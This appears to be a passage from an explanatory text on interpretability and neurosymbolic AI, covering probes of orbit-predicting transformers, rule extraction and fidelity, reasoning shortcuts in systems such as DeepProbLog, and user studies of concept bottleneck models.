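Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to how the transformer was trained. When each bin has its own token, neighbouring positions start out as unrelated symbols, and the network has to learn which ones are close together. In Vafa and colleagues' released transformer, linear probes on the token vectors explained only about 86% of the variation in the coordinates. Liu and colleagues argue that without a good map of space, a network can't work out distances reliably, let alone forces.

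The researchers trained transformers on a simpler problem, a single planet circling a fixed sun, and represented positions as plain coordinates instead of tokens. They added noise to the positions during training, which taught the networks to recover from their own small errors. The networks then predicted orbits well, but what they learned depended on how many past positions they were given. The table shows how much of the variation linear probes explained.

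| Positions the network could see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 90% | about 99.8% |
| 2 | about 99.9% | about 90% |

With a long history, the transformer seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler would have done. With only two positions, it represents the force. To see why, consider the standard approximation for a short time step:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

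The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. A network that predicts accurately from two positions must therefore have computed the acceleration in some form, so it's not very surprising that a probe can find the force. The networks with a longer history also predicted more accurately, so training for accuracy alone would favour the ellipse. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that using a probe requires knowing what to look for, and that their network never produces an equation.

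Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the test may destroy the knowledge it is meant to reveal, because fine-tuning changes the network. They repeated the orbit experiment with the trained network frozen and applied the same linear probe at every time step. They report recovering the inverse-square pattern on systems outside the training range with a correlation above 0.90, compared with about 0.05 after fine-tuning. They found that fine-tuning made the deeper layers discard quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and rely on constants such as mass. This would fit the formulas that Vafa and colleagues found, since three of the five contain a mass but no distance.

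Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tried the same methods on networks that had not learned to simulate a supernova well. The frozen probe did badly, as it should, but a fully fine-tuned network still estimated the energy quite accurately.

The two replies are hard to combine. If the token vectors represent space too poorly for the transformer to compute distances, as Liu and colleagues believe, a frozen probe shouldn't find an inverse-square force in a transformer of the same kind, unless later layers correct the representation. The probe results also don't fully answer the original objection, because a network can encode information and still not generalise from it, as Othello-GPT does with the board. Editing the network's representation of the force and checking whether the predicted orbit changes to match would at least show whether the network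 uses that representation to predict orbits.

### Rules extracted from classifiers

For a network that classifies its inputs, the counterpart of a formula is a list of if–then rules. Researchers have extracted such rules since the 1990s. Trepan, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik introduced in the mid-1990s, runs many inputs through the network and grows a decision tree that imitates its outputs. Methods of this type are called pedagogical because the network serves as a teacher. Decompositional methods, such as FERNN, build rules from the network's hidden units.

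*Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) compares its own method with these two on the accuracy of the rules and on their fidelity, which is how closely their classifications match the network's:

fidelity = inputs that the rules and the network classify alike ÷ all inputs tested

Accuracy compares the rules with the right answers, so rules can have perfect fidelity to a network that is often wrong. Fidelity is also a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because it compares only the outputs, not the computations that produced them.

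Suppose the zebra classifier described earlier responds only to dry grass, and someone extracts the rule "if the animal is striped, it is a zebra". They test the rule on 100 photographs:

| | Dry grass | No dry grass |
|---|---|---|
| Striped animal | 47 | 3 |
| Plain animal | 2 | 48 |

The rule and the network agree on the 47 striped animals in dry grass and the 48 plain animals elsewhere, so the fidelity is 95%. But if the next 100 photographs show zebras on concrete and plain horses in dry grass, the two disagree every time and the fidelity is 0%. Stripes and dry grass appeared together in the first set, so a high score there couldn't show which of them the network was using, even with more photographs of that kind.

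### Rules for the parts of a network

Decompositional methods analyze the network's internal computation. *NN2Rules* (2022) applies to networks whose neurons output a weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. As long as the same neurons are active, such a network computes a single weighted sum of its inputs. The method works out the conditions for each set of active neurons layer by layer and joins them with "and". These rules closely follow the network's computation, but their number can grow quickly. If ten neurons have two rules each, the method has to consider up to 1,024 combinations for the next layer.

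Image networks are usually too large for this, so researchers approximate them. Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020), in *ERIC*, wrote logic programs for an image network's kernels, the small filters that scan a picture for a pattern. The programs' accuracy followed the network's, but they lost information, particularly when the researchers chained approximations of several layers. NeSyFOLD, which Sawant and Krejčí (2026) describe in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, treats each kernel as on or off and passes the results to a program that learns rules with exceptions. For example, it might learn that a picture shows a zebra if kernel 12 is on, unless kernel 40 is also on. Someone still has to find out what kernels 12 and 40 respond to, and the names they choose can be wrong in the same ways as names for a sparse autoencoder's features.

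In *CRISP*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) studied networks whose last hidden layer has 256 neurons, and treated each neuron as on or off. For every neuron, they trained a separate rule learner, called a Tsetlin machine, to predict its state from the image's pixels using 50 clauses, such as "this pixel is brighter than a certain level and that one is not". They measure fidelity for the neurons rather than the final answer, as the share of test images on which the clauses reproduce a neuron's state, averaged over all 256.

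They also ran a harder test. They gave the reconstructed neuron states to the network's own output layer and measured how often it still chose the right class. These are the results for a network with binary weights and activations:

| Images | Fidelity to the neurons | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy with reconstructed neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 84.3% | 99.0% | 84.7% |
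| Clothing | 85.1% | 87.8% | 78.4% |
| Handwritten Japanese characters | 73.7% | 96.9% | 58.8% |

Always guessing a neuron's more common state would be right about 65% of the time on average, so the fidelity figures are less impressive than they look. The last column is more informative. Its test, like causal abstraction, requires a match at an intermediate step. The reconstructed neurons carry much of the information the output layer uses, but for the Japanese characters, moderate errors in many neurons add up to a large loss.

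Even a perfect score would leave most of the computation unexplained, because the clauses link the pixels to the last hidden layer and skip every layer in between. Chan and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole network transparent. A single network also has 12,800 clauses about individual pixels, which is a lot to read, so the researchers combined the clauses into maps that show which parts of an image they refer to.

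### Reasons to use the rules anyway

Extracted rules summarise what a network does on a certain range of inputs, but they might not describe how the network works. In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that such explanations must be wrong somewhere, since one that matched the network everywhere would make the network unnecessary. For high-stakes decisions, she recommended using models that people can read in the first place.

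A summary can still be useful. Someone who needs to predict a network's answers on familiar kinds of input can use rules with 95% fidelity, provided they know what inputs the figure covers and can tolerate the errors. Readers can also use the rules to decide what to test. For example, one photograph of a zebra on concrete may be enough to refute the zebra rule as an account of the network. Townsend and colleagues suggest using their programs to pick out kernels that deserve closer study. Because the clauses in CRISP stay the same for every image, different people can examine the same ones, which isn't possible with an explanation written for a single prediction.

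Rules can also replace the network. Whether they describe its mechanism then no longer matters, because the rules themselves produce the answer. Lemos and colleagues replaced f with Newton's formula, and their predictions improved. *Bern2Edge* (2026), which converts networks to run on small devices, reports rules with 91.8% fidelity on a set of telescope data, so they disagree with the network on about one input in twelve. When the rules are used instead of the network, a disagreement makes the result worse only if the network was right.

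## Digit sums and driving rules: logic attached to a learned perceiver

A classifier already works without the rules researchers extract from it, whereas a neurosymbolic system, like the one sketched earlier for zebras, needs both its network and its written rules from the start. But training usually rewards only the final answer, so the network can learn the wrong meanings for its symbols, as the zebra network did when it swapped "horse" and "striped".

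### Learning digits from their sums

DeepProbLog, which Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a programming language for building such systems. It extends the logic language Prolog with probabilities that can come from a neural network. In its best-known demonstration, each training example is a pair of handwritten digit images labeled only with the digits' sum, so the network has to learn to read individual digits from the sums.

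For each image, the network outputs a probability for every digit. The program then adds up the probabilities of all the pairs of digits that give the right sum. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a survey of how such systems go wrong, give the general form, which for addition is

p(y | x) = sum of p(c | x) over every reading c that gives y under the rules

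Here x is the pair of images, y is the label and c is a reading of both images. Suppose the images show a 2 and a 3, the label is 5, and a partly trained network gives these probabilities:

| Digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Second image | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |

Three readings with a probability above zero add up to 5:

- 2 and 3: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
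- 3 and 2: 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12
- 4 and 1: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

The probability of the label is therefore 0.43. Training adjusts the network's weights to increase the logarithm of this number. The reading "2 and 3" supplies 70% of the 0.43, while the network gave the first image a 60% chance of being a 2, so training pushes that 60% up. It pushes the chances of 3 and 4 down, because they supply 28% and 2% of the total but had probabilities of 30% and 10%. However, the sum alone doesn't establish that the first image is a 2. If the network had initially given "3 and 2" a higher probability than "2 and 3", the same step would have strengthened that reading instead.

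Two digit images have 100 possible readings, and each further digit multiplies that number by ten. DeepProbLog avoids listing them all by compiling the rules into a circuit that reuses repeated parts of the calculation. This often helps a great deal, but the circuit can still become exponentially large (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*).

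Other systems combine the same two parts differently. Semantic Loss uses the rules only as a penalty during training, so the trained network's answers may still break them. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Abductive learning works backwards from the labelled sum to find a reading of the digits that fits it and is close to the network's guess, then trains the network as if that reading were correct.

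### When "2" means 3

Suppose the training data contain only the digits 0 to 4 and four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, use this benchmark to show that a network can get every sum right in three ways:

| Image shows | Intended reading | First wrong reading | Second wrong reading |
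|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The first two sums fix the readings of 0 and 1. If the network reads a 2 as some number a, it must read a 3 as 5 − a and a 4 as 6 − a. The value of a can't be below 2, because 6 − a would then be more than 4. That leaves the correct reading, a = 2, and two wrong ones, a = 3 and a = 4, which are reasoning shortcuts. With either shortcut, the system still gives correct sums for new images of the same pairs of digits. But given images of a 3 and a 4, it answers 5 if a = 3 and 3 if a = 4, instead of 7.

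Weaker training signals allow even cruder solutions. Marra and colleagues describe a version with three images, where the only requirement is that the first two digits add up to the third. A network can satisfy this requirement by reading every image as 0.

More varied training data can remove the shortcuts in the addition task. If the data include every pair of digits, some examples show the same digit twice. Two 3s add up to 6, so a network that reads each image separately, and reads all 3s alike, has to read them as 3. The same holds for every other digit, so such a network has no shortcuts left. Wang and colleagues proved in 2023 that a low error on the sums then guarantees a low error on the digits, but the guarantee is loose. For pairs of images, the bound on the digit error shrinks only with the square root of the error on the sums, so one wrong sum in 10,000 could still mean a digit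 error rate on the order of one in 100.

With the XOR rule, more data doesn't help a network learn which digit is which. Suppose each example has two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and the answer is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. A network that classifies every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets every possible example right.

### The condition for a shortcut

Marconato and colleagues also use a simplified driving task with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". Let g be the true combination of the two concepts in a scene, α(g) the combination the network outputs, and β(c) the decision that the rule gives for a combination c. If the network is certain of its outputs, α is a reasoning shortcut when

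α(g) ≠ g for at least one g, but β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

and the network is able to learn α. Suppose all four combinations occur in training. A scene with neither a pedestrian nor a red light is the only one where the car may go, so the network has to read it correctly. The other three combinations all mean "stop", and the network can output any of the three for each of them. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 remappings that preserve every decision. One is the intended reading, and the other 26 are shortcuts. In one of them, the network swaps pedestrians and red lights. In another, it outputs "red light" and nothing else whenever the car has to stop.

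In general, if M combinations give the same label, they multiply the number of possible remappings by Mᴹ. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9, so that sum alone contributes a factor of ten billion. Across all the sums from 0 to 18, there are about 5 × 10⁷⁸ ways to remap the hundred pairs without changing any sum. A network that processes both images together could in principle learn any of them, whereas one that processes each image separately is left with only the intended reading.

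A similar restriction would solve the driving problem. If the "pedestrian" output could depend only on pedestrians and the "red light" output only on red lights, only the intended reading would preserve every decision. But the system would first have to find the pedestrians and traffic lights in the picture, and object detectors make mistakes.

Changing the logic engine doesn't remove these shortcuts. When the network's symbol predictions are certain, all the systems described above derive the same conclusions from them, so the same wrong readings fit the labels. For DeepProbLog and some of the others, if the count of shortcuts is zero, a network that fits the labels perfectly must have learned the intended concepts. The proof assumes unlimited data, images that always determine their concepts, and concepts that always determine the label.

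A count above zero means that wrong readings are possible, but it doesn't measure how likely training is to end in one. Marconato and colleagues cite many published systems that learned such shortcuts under ordinary training, including some in the early work on DeepProbLog.

### From a wrong meaning to a wrong action

Suppose a car's network has learned to output "red light" for every pedestrian. Someone steps into the road where there is no traffic light. The network outputs "red light" but not "pedestrian", and the rule makes the car stop. The decision is correct, but the explanation that the car stopped for a red light is false.

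The manufacturer then installs the same network in an ambulance and adds a rule that the vehicle may go in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. In the same scene, the network produces the same two outputs. There is an emergency and "pedestrian" is "no", so the program correctly applies the rule and gives "go", and the ambulance drives towards the person in the road. Tests of the car's decisions would not have revealed the problem, however many scenes they covered, because stopping was always right.

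The shortcut is harmless if people only need the car's original decisions. It causes problems when they reuse the symbols under new rules or read them as an explanation, which are two of the main reasons for having named symbols. It also undermines formal checks, because a proof that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is "yes" doesn't guarantee that it stops for real pedestrians if the output doesn't track them.

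### How hard it is to rule shortcuts out

Engineers can look for shortcuts before they train anything, because the definition of a shortcut depends only on the rules and on which combinations occur in the data. Takemura and colleagues studied how hard this is in general. Checking whether a proposed wrong reading fits all the constraints is easy, but deciding that no wrong reading fits is coNP-complete, as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. No known method does this quickly in every case. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, as hard as counting a formula's solutions. Finding the smallest set of extra constraints, from a given list, that removes every shortcut is NP-hard.

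A simpler test is to swap two names and check whether the constraints still hold. If they all do, there is a shortcut, but there can be shortcuts even when every swap breaks a constraint. Suppose three images show 0, 1 and 2, and the constraints are that the second is one more than the first and the third is one more than the second, modulo 3. The readings 0, 1, 2; 1, 2, 0; and 2, 0, 1 all fit, although no swap of two names turns one of them into another.

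These results concern the worst case, but the search took about half a second or less on each of eight benchmark tasks. The table shows how many wrong readings Takemura and colleagues found. The last column shows how many outputs they had to fix to their intended meaning to remove all shortcuts. They used a step-by-step procedure that doesn't always find the smallest number.

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts if each name is used exactly once | Outputs fixed |
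|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of digits | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The four sums above | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sums of even and odd digits | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Digit equations | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Visual logic (Kandinsky) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| Visual logic (CLE4EVR) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | failed |
| Driving, real images (BDD-OIA) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
| Driving, synthetic images (SDD-OIA) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | failed |

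The digit tasks need very few labels. On Kandinsky and BDD-OIA, the procedure fixed every output, so the rules did not reduce the number of labels needed. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the harder tasks, because the researchers used only two to eight made-up examples for each of the last four tasks, and real training data could rule out more readings. They also stopped each search at 10,000 readings.

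The failures on SDD-OIA and CLE4EVR are puzzling. Takemura and colleagues link the SDD-OIA failure to the difficulty of finding a smallest repair. But the procedure had 100 rounds, and fixing all 21 outputs would leave only the intended reading, even if no smaller repair exists. On CLE4EVR, choosing outputs at random worked in 80% of runs, with about seven of the eight outputs fixed.

### Labels and extra tasks

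The most direct remedy is to label some images with the concepts they show, and a few well-chosen labels can be enough. Suppose four images show 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the model must assign each a different one of these digits so that the first and fourth add up to 3, as do the second and third. Eight readings satisfy these constraints. Labelling the first image leaves two, and labelling the second as well leaves one. In favourable cases like this, the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of readings, but in the worst case every ambiguous output needs its own label.

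This calculation assumes that one label fixes what an output means for every input. A flexible network that processes a whole street scene could learn the right meaning for the labelled combinations of concepts and a wrong one for the rest. Ruling out every shortcut might then require labels for every combination, of which 21 yes-or-no concepts have about two million. Vision-language models can supply labels more cheaply, but they sometimes get basic visual concepts wrong.

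A variant that needs fewer labels uses prototypes, a handful of labelled examples for each concept. The network classifies a new image by its distance from these examples in the network's vector space. If the images of each concept form a separate cluster there, this can reduce the number of shortcuts as much as full labelling. Marconato and colleagues report that both methods removed all shortcuts on digit arithmetic and visual logic. On BDD-OIA, the task that most resembles a real application, they found that neither method did. Abductive learning and a term that encourages the network to use all its concepts also failed to remove every shortcut on that task.

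Designers can also add rules, such as one requiring that a scene never contain both a red and a green light. A network that outputs "red light" for pedestrians then breaks the rule whenever a pedestrian is standing near a green light. This works only if such scenes occur in the data, and it isn't an option for arithmetic, where the rules of addition are fixed.

Another approach is to train the same network on several tasks. In the example with four sums, suppose the system also has to give the products. If it reads the 2 as 3 and the 4 as 3, it answers 9 for 2 × 4 instead of 8. If it reads the 2 as 4 and the 3 as 1, it answers 4 for 2 × 3 instead of 6. Training on products as well as sums therefore rules out both shortcuts, but it requires a second set of labels.

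But an extra task may rule out fewer misreadings than expected. A network trained on both the sums and the products of two pairs, 4 and 5 (sum 9, product 20) and 3 and 2 (sum 5, product 6), could still read every 4 as 5 and every 5 as 4, because neither sums nor products depend on the order of the numbers. Marconato and colleagues, who give this example, state incorrectly that only the intended reading gets all four answers right. Asking whether the first number is greater than the second would rule out the swap.

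### Reconstruction and uncertainty

One remedy that needs no extra labels is reconstruction, in which a second network redraws the image from the concepts and is penalized for differences. Both wrong readings of the four sums lead to penalties, because one treats 2 and 4 as the same digit and the other treats 1 and 3 as the same digit, so the concepts don't specify which digit to draw. Reconstruction doesn't prevent a swap, because a network that reads every 4 as 5 and every 5 as 4 still distinguishes the two. It also adds computation to training, and redrawing a street scene from a few concepts is much harder than redrawing a digit.

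If a network has only shuffled the names, someone can label a few images afterwards and rename the outputs. Renaming doesn't help when the network has merged two concepts, because a new name can't separate them.

Where shortcuts remain, a system can at least report which concepts are ambiguous. Most systems don't, partly because many of them compute the probabilities for each image independently. Suppose two images show a 1 and a 0, and the rule is XOR. The readings "1 and 0" and "0 and 1" both give the right answer, so a network that reported the ambiguity would give each a probability of one half. But if the network treats the images independently and gives each a 50% chance of being a 1, "1 and 1" and "0 and 0" get a probability of one quarter each, and both give the wrong answer. Training for correct answers therefore pushes the network to commit to one reading, even though nothing in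 the data favours it.

A method called bears, introduced in 2024, trains several networks and rewards them for learning different concepts. One might output "red light" for pedestrians while another does the opposite. Their average prediction is uncertain about pedestrians and red lights but confident about green lights. Five to ten networks are enough in practice. The uncertainty also shows which concepts to label first, and in experiments, labelling those first removed shortcuts with fewer labels than the usual ways of choosing examples. NeSyDM, a more recent method, trains a single diffusion model that can represent "either 1 and 0 or 0 and 1" directly. It equalled or beat bears in tests of how well confidence matched accuracy.

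*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf, 2026) describes a method that needs only one ordinary network. It finds the relabellings that leave every answer unchanged and averages the network's predictions over them. In the XOR example, a network that gives "1 and 0" a probability of 95% and "0 and 1" 5% would end up giving each 50%, and the probability of the right answer would stay the same. On handwritten-digit benchmarks, Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf report that the resulting confidence was more accurate than that of an ensemble trained for diversity. The method is exact only when the relabelling is a true symmetry of the data, so it suits swapped concepts better than merged ones.

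These methods give the ambulance's designers a reason to check the "pedestrian" output before reusing it, but none of them determines whether there is a pedestrian in the road.

### Symbols as checkpoints

Many of the methods in earlier sections look for meaning in a network after training. In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Xiaocong Yang (2026; not the Yang who led the Llama study) argues that this is too late for AI agents that take actions. Yang proposes building models that pass through readable checkpoints on the way to an answer. People must be able to understand what a checkpoint means without a separate tool, and changing its value must change the steps that follow.

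Yang's example is a customer-service agent that handles a refund request. One checkpoint is the refund amount, which someone can inspect or correct before the company pays. Yang argues that a language model's written reasoning can't replace such checkpoints, because it may not reflect the computation behind the answer. A concept bottleneck model, which passes its whole prediction through one layer of named concepts, has only one checkpoint, and Yang considers that too few to find the faulty step in a longer computation. Making every part of a network readable would be excessive, since the network could no longer store many features in overlapping directions.

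The proposal has an advantage over probing. To probe a trained network, researchers have to find a map between its activations and a program's variables, and a flexible map can perform the program's computation itself. In a neurosymbolic system, the program reads the symbol directly, so researchers can see which value it used without a map. For example, if someone changes "pedestrian" from "no" to "yes", the rule no longer permits the ambulance to go.

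The position paper includes no experiments, and Yang acknowledges that most existing systems use small networks and work in narrow domains. Nobody has built a symbolic vocabulary as broad as a language model's. Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to write down general knowledge by hand, shows how difficult that is.

Reasoning shortcuts also mean that a readable name doesn't guarantee the intended meaning. An inspector who saw only the ambulance's checkpoints, "emergency: yes", "red light: yes" and "pedestrian: no", would have no reason to object. The refund amount is a better checkpoint because the inspector can compare it with the receipt, whereas checking "pedestrian" requires the picture.

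Marra and colleagues see a similar limit to these explanations. They accept that neurosymbolic systems are typically interpretable by design if the reasoning isn't too complex and the network's symbols mean what the rules assume. The explanation is then faithful to the symbolic computation, but it doesn't explain how the network arrived at its symbols. For that, they suggest methods such as tracing circuits inside the network. A person can check the ambulance's rules by reading them, but has to test the "pedestrian" output on labelled pictures, including some with pedestrians and no red light.

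## Bird species and phishing emails: whether people can check named concepts

Nobody labelled the pedestrians for the car's network, so its "pedestrian" output could come to mean something else while every decision stayed correct. In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model, which usually prevents most such reasoning shortcuts because people label the concepts in the training data as well as the answers. A user can then look at the concepts behind an answer, correct any that are wrong, and see whether the answer changes. Researchers have only recently tested whether people do this well, and whether it helps them.

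### From a picture to concepts to a species

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. A concept detector, g, turns an input x into one score for each named concept. A label predictor, f, which is usually a weighted sum, turns the scores into an answer:

answer = f(g(x))

The picture affects the answer only through the scores. Developers can train the two parts separately, one after the other, or together.

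Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built a model of this kind to tell Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows. It scores each concept from −1 (absent) to 1 (present), and a positive total means Savannah. The version below uses three concepts instead of the real model's six, and its weights and scores are invented.

| Concept | Weight | Score | Weight × score | After a correction |
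|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-coloured chest | −1.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| White throat | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Striped chest | 2 | −0.8 | −1.6 | 2 |
| Total | | | −0.7 | 2.9 |

The probability of a Savannah sparrow is 1/(1 + e^−total). With a total of −0.7, it is 0.33, so the model answers "Le Conte's". Someone who sees stripes on the bird's chest sets the stripe score to 1. This raises the total to 2.9 and the probability to 0.95, and the answer changes to "Savannah".

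This is an intervention, like changing a disc in Othello-GPT, but nobody has to search for the right direction first. The table faithfully explains the last step, but not how the detector produced −0.8 for a bird with stripes.

### What a graded score can carry

The name "striped chest" suggests that the label predictor learns one thing from the score, which is whether the chest has stripes. A graded score can contain more than that. Suppose a detector with scores from 0 to 1 gives 100 birds a score above 0.5, so that all of them count as striped:

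| Score for "striped chest" | Savannah | Le Conte's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 40 |

A label predictor that receives only "striped" can do no better than guess, since there are 50 birds of each species. One that receives the score can answer "Savannah" for 0.9 and "Le Conte's" for 0.6, and it will be right 80% of the time. Researchers call this leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines its amount as

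leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the label, c is the on/off value, ĉ is the graded score, and H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Here the uncertainty about the species is 1 bit given "striped" and 0.72 bits given the score as well, so the leakage is 0.28 bits. The lower scores might mean that Le Conte's sparrows have fainter stripes. They might also mean that the detector responds to the shape of the head. The name doesn't reveal which, and a person who corrects the score to 1 erases the extra information along with any error.

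The effect can be large. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes artificial data whose concepts are deliberately unrelated to the label. Models that used graded concept scores still predicted the label with high accuracy, but accuracy fell to about 0.5, the level of guessing, when the models received only on/off values. On/off values also omit the detector's uncertainty. To estimate it, the researchers ran a randomly perturbed detector many times, converted each result to "on" or "off", and averaged those values. When they averaged the graded scores instead, the leak returned.

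Even detectors that predict the concept labels accurately can leak. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a test that starts with the concepts least related to the label and adds the others one by one. At each step, one classifier predicts the label from the true concept values and another predicts it from the detectors' scores. If the classifier using the scores ever does better, the scores must contain information beyond the named concepts. Scores can also carry information about one another, as when the score for "white throat" partly reflects stripes. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) measures this separately. It compares pairs of models with similar accuracy but different amounts of leakage, which users could not tell apart by accuracy alone.

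### Whether people decide better

Checking a model with named concepts can mean trying to spot a wrong concept, predict the model's answer, or make a better decision oneself. A person can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. For example, they may notice that the model missed a bird's stripes without knowing whether that affects its answer, or predict the answer without being able to identify the sparrow themselves.

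Bogani and colleagues mainly measured decisions. They ran two online studies with 705 participants in total, after exclusions. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people told the two sparrows apart. Each person classified ten items and got no feedback. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right about eight and wrong about two, and assigned people to one of four kinds of support:

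- no help
- the model's answer only
- the answer with six concepts, shown as blue boxes if the model had detected them and grey boxes if not
- the same display, with boxes that people could click to change a concept and see the model's new answer

The email concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request". The researchers removed senders' addresses, which are a strong clue but weren't used by the model. This made the task harder and less realistic than sorting one's own inbox. The table shows how often participants were right.

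| Support | Emails | Sparrows | Sparrows the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| Answer and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| Answer and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% |

With emails, all three supported groups did significantly better than the unaided group and didn't differ significantly from one another. With sparrows, only the two groups that were shown concepts did clearly better than the unaided group, but they weren't significantly better than the group shown only the model's answer. People shown concepts scored about three points higher than the 80% they would have scored by copying the model every time.

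Explanations should be most useful when the model is wrong. On the emails it got wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.047). But the unaided group did about as well as the group with fixed concepts. The concepts seem to have protected people from a misleading answer, but there is no sign that they helped people notice anything they would otherwise have missed.

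Even this result didn't hold in the sparrow study. Estimates from the rounded averages suggest that unaided people correctly identified roughly 70% of the sparrows the model got wrong, compared with 50% to 55% for people given the model's answer alone or with fixed concepts. None of these differences was significant, though the largest came close (p = 0.058). In this study, fixed concepts helped mainly when the model was right, perhaps because they made a correct answer more convincing.

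The people left in the unaided sparrow group may also have been unusually careful. Bogani and colleagues excluded 38% of the people they recruited for that study, mostly for failing attention checks, and two thirds of those failures were in the unaided group. If so, the study understates the benefit of help. The researchers stopped assigning people fully at random towards the end, to even out the groups, but the results were the same without these late recruits.

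Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) ran two smaller studies in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. In the first, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology judged whether each of ten photographs showed melanoma or a harmless growth that can resemble it. The model they were given used 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and was right about seven of the ten. All the participants could change the concepts with sliders. The seven who did were right 78.6% of the time and the other five 78.0%, but with so few people, a benefit or harm would have been hard to detect.

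In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with advice from either an accurate model or one that the researchers had deliberately made worse. The concepts described the cards, such as the total of the player's hand. Players were scored on how often they chose the best available move, regardless of luck. Showing the concepts raised the score from 84.6% to 91.0% with the accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the worse one. Letting people change the concepts brought no significant further gain. Each group had only 13 people, and Furby and colleagues used one-sided tests, which make it easier to reach significance.

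The two papers have fairly similar results. Seeing concepts seems to help people a little, at least compared with having no help, and being able to change them adds little on average.

### Spotting a wrong concept

Participants in the studies by Bogani and colleagues changed concepts more often when the model had them wrong, so they weren't clicking at random:

| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
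| Average number of changes over ten items | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| People who never made a change | 36% | 35% |
| Wrong concepts that people changed | 22% | 33% |
| Right concepts that people changed | 9% | 5% |
| Accuracy on items with at least one change | 82% | 88% |
| Accuracy on items with no change | 83% | 79% |

Still, participants left most wrong concepts unchanged. Even those who clicked at least once changed only about half of the wrong concepts for sparrows and a third for emails.

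In the sparrow task, people who made corrections tended to make better decisions. Excluding those who never clicked raises accuracy in the group that could make corrections to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the model's answer. However, the people who clicked may simply have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues reply that excluding the same kind of participant from the email study produced no comparable gain. This is a partial answer, because motivated people can benefit from making corrections only if the corrections improve the model's answer.

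Correcting the concepts could hardly improve the email model's accuracy. Bogani and colleagues tested how accurate each model would be with perfect concept detectors by feeding the dataset's own concept labels straight into its label predictor. The email model was right 93% of the time, up from 92.3% with its real detectors, while the sparrow model went from 81.4% to 100%. The researchers conclude that concept bottleneck models help when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people use the interactive part. The two tasks differed in all three respects and in how much corrections could improve accuracy, so the studies can't show which difference mattered.

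It can also be unclear whether the model is wrong about a concept. Two of the researchers independently judged the concepts in the study items and agreed on 90% of the judgments for sparrows and 74% for emails. Whether an email has an "operational tone" is partly a matter of opinion, so someone who overrules the model may just be using the phrase differently.

The names caused a further problem because the researchers had renamed several concepts to make them easier to understand. The detector behind "crested head" had learned from pictures labelled "brown crown", but participants were told that a crest is a small tuft of raised feathers. A participant could correctly see no tuft on a bird whose crown the detector had correctly identified as brown. The participant would then disagree with the model and be unable to tell why from the picture or the boxes. The labels in the bird dataset, which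 is standard in this field, are also unreliable because they describe the species and not the individual photograph. A sparrow photographed from behind may still be labelled as having a striped breast. Bogani and colleagues avoided this by choosing photographs that showed all the relevant parts and checking the labels by hand.

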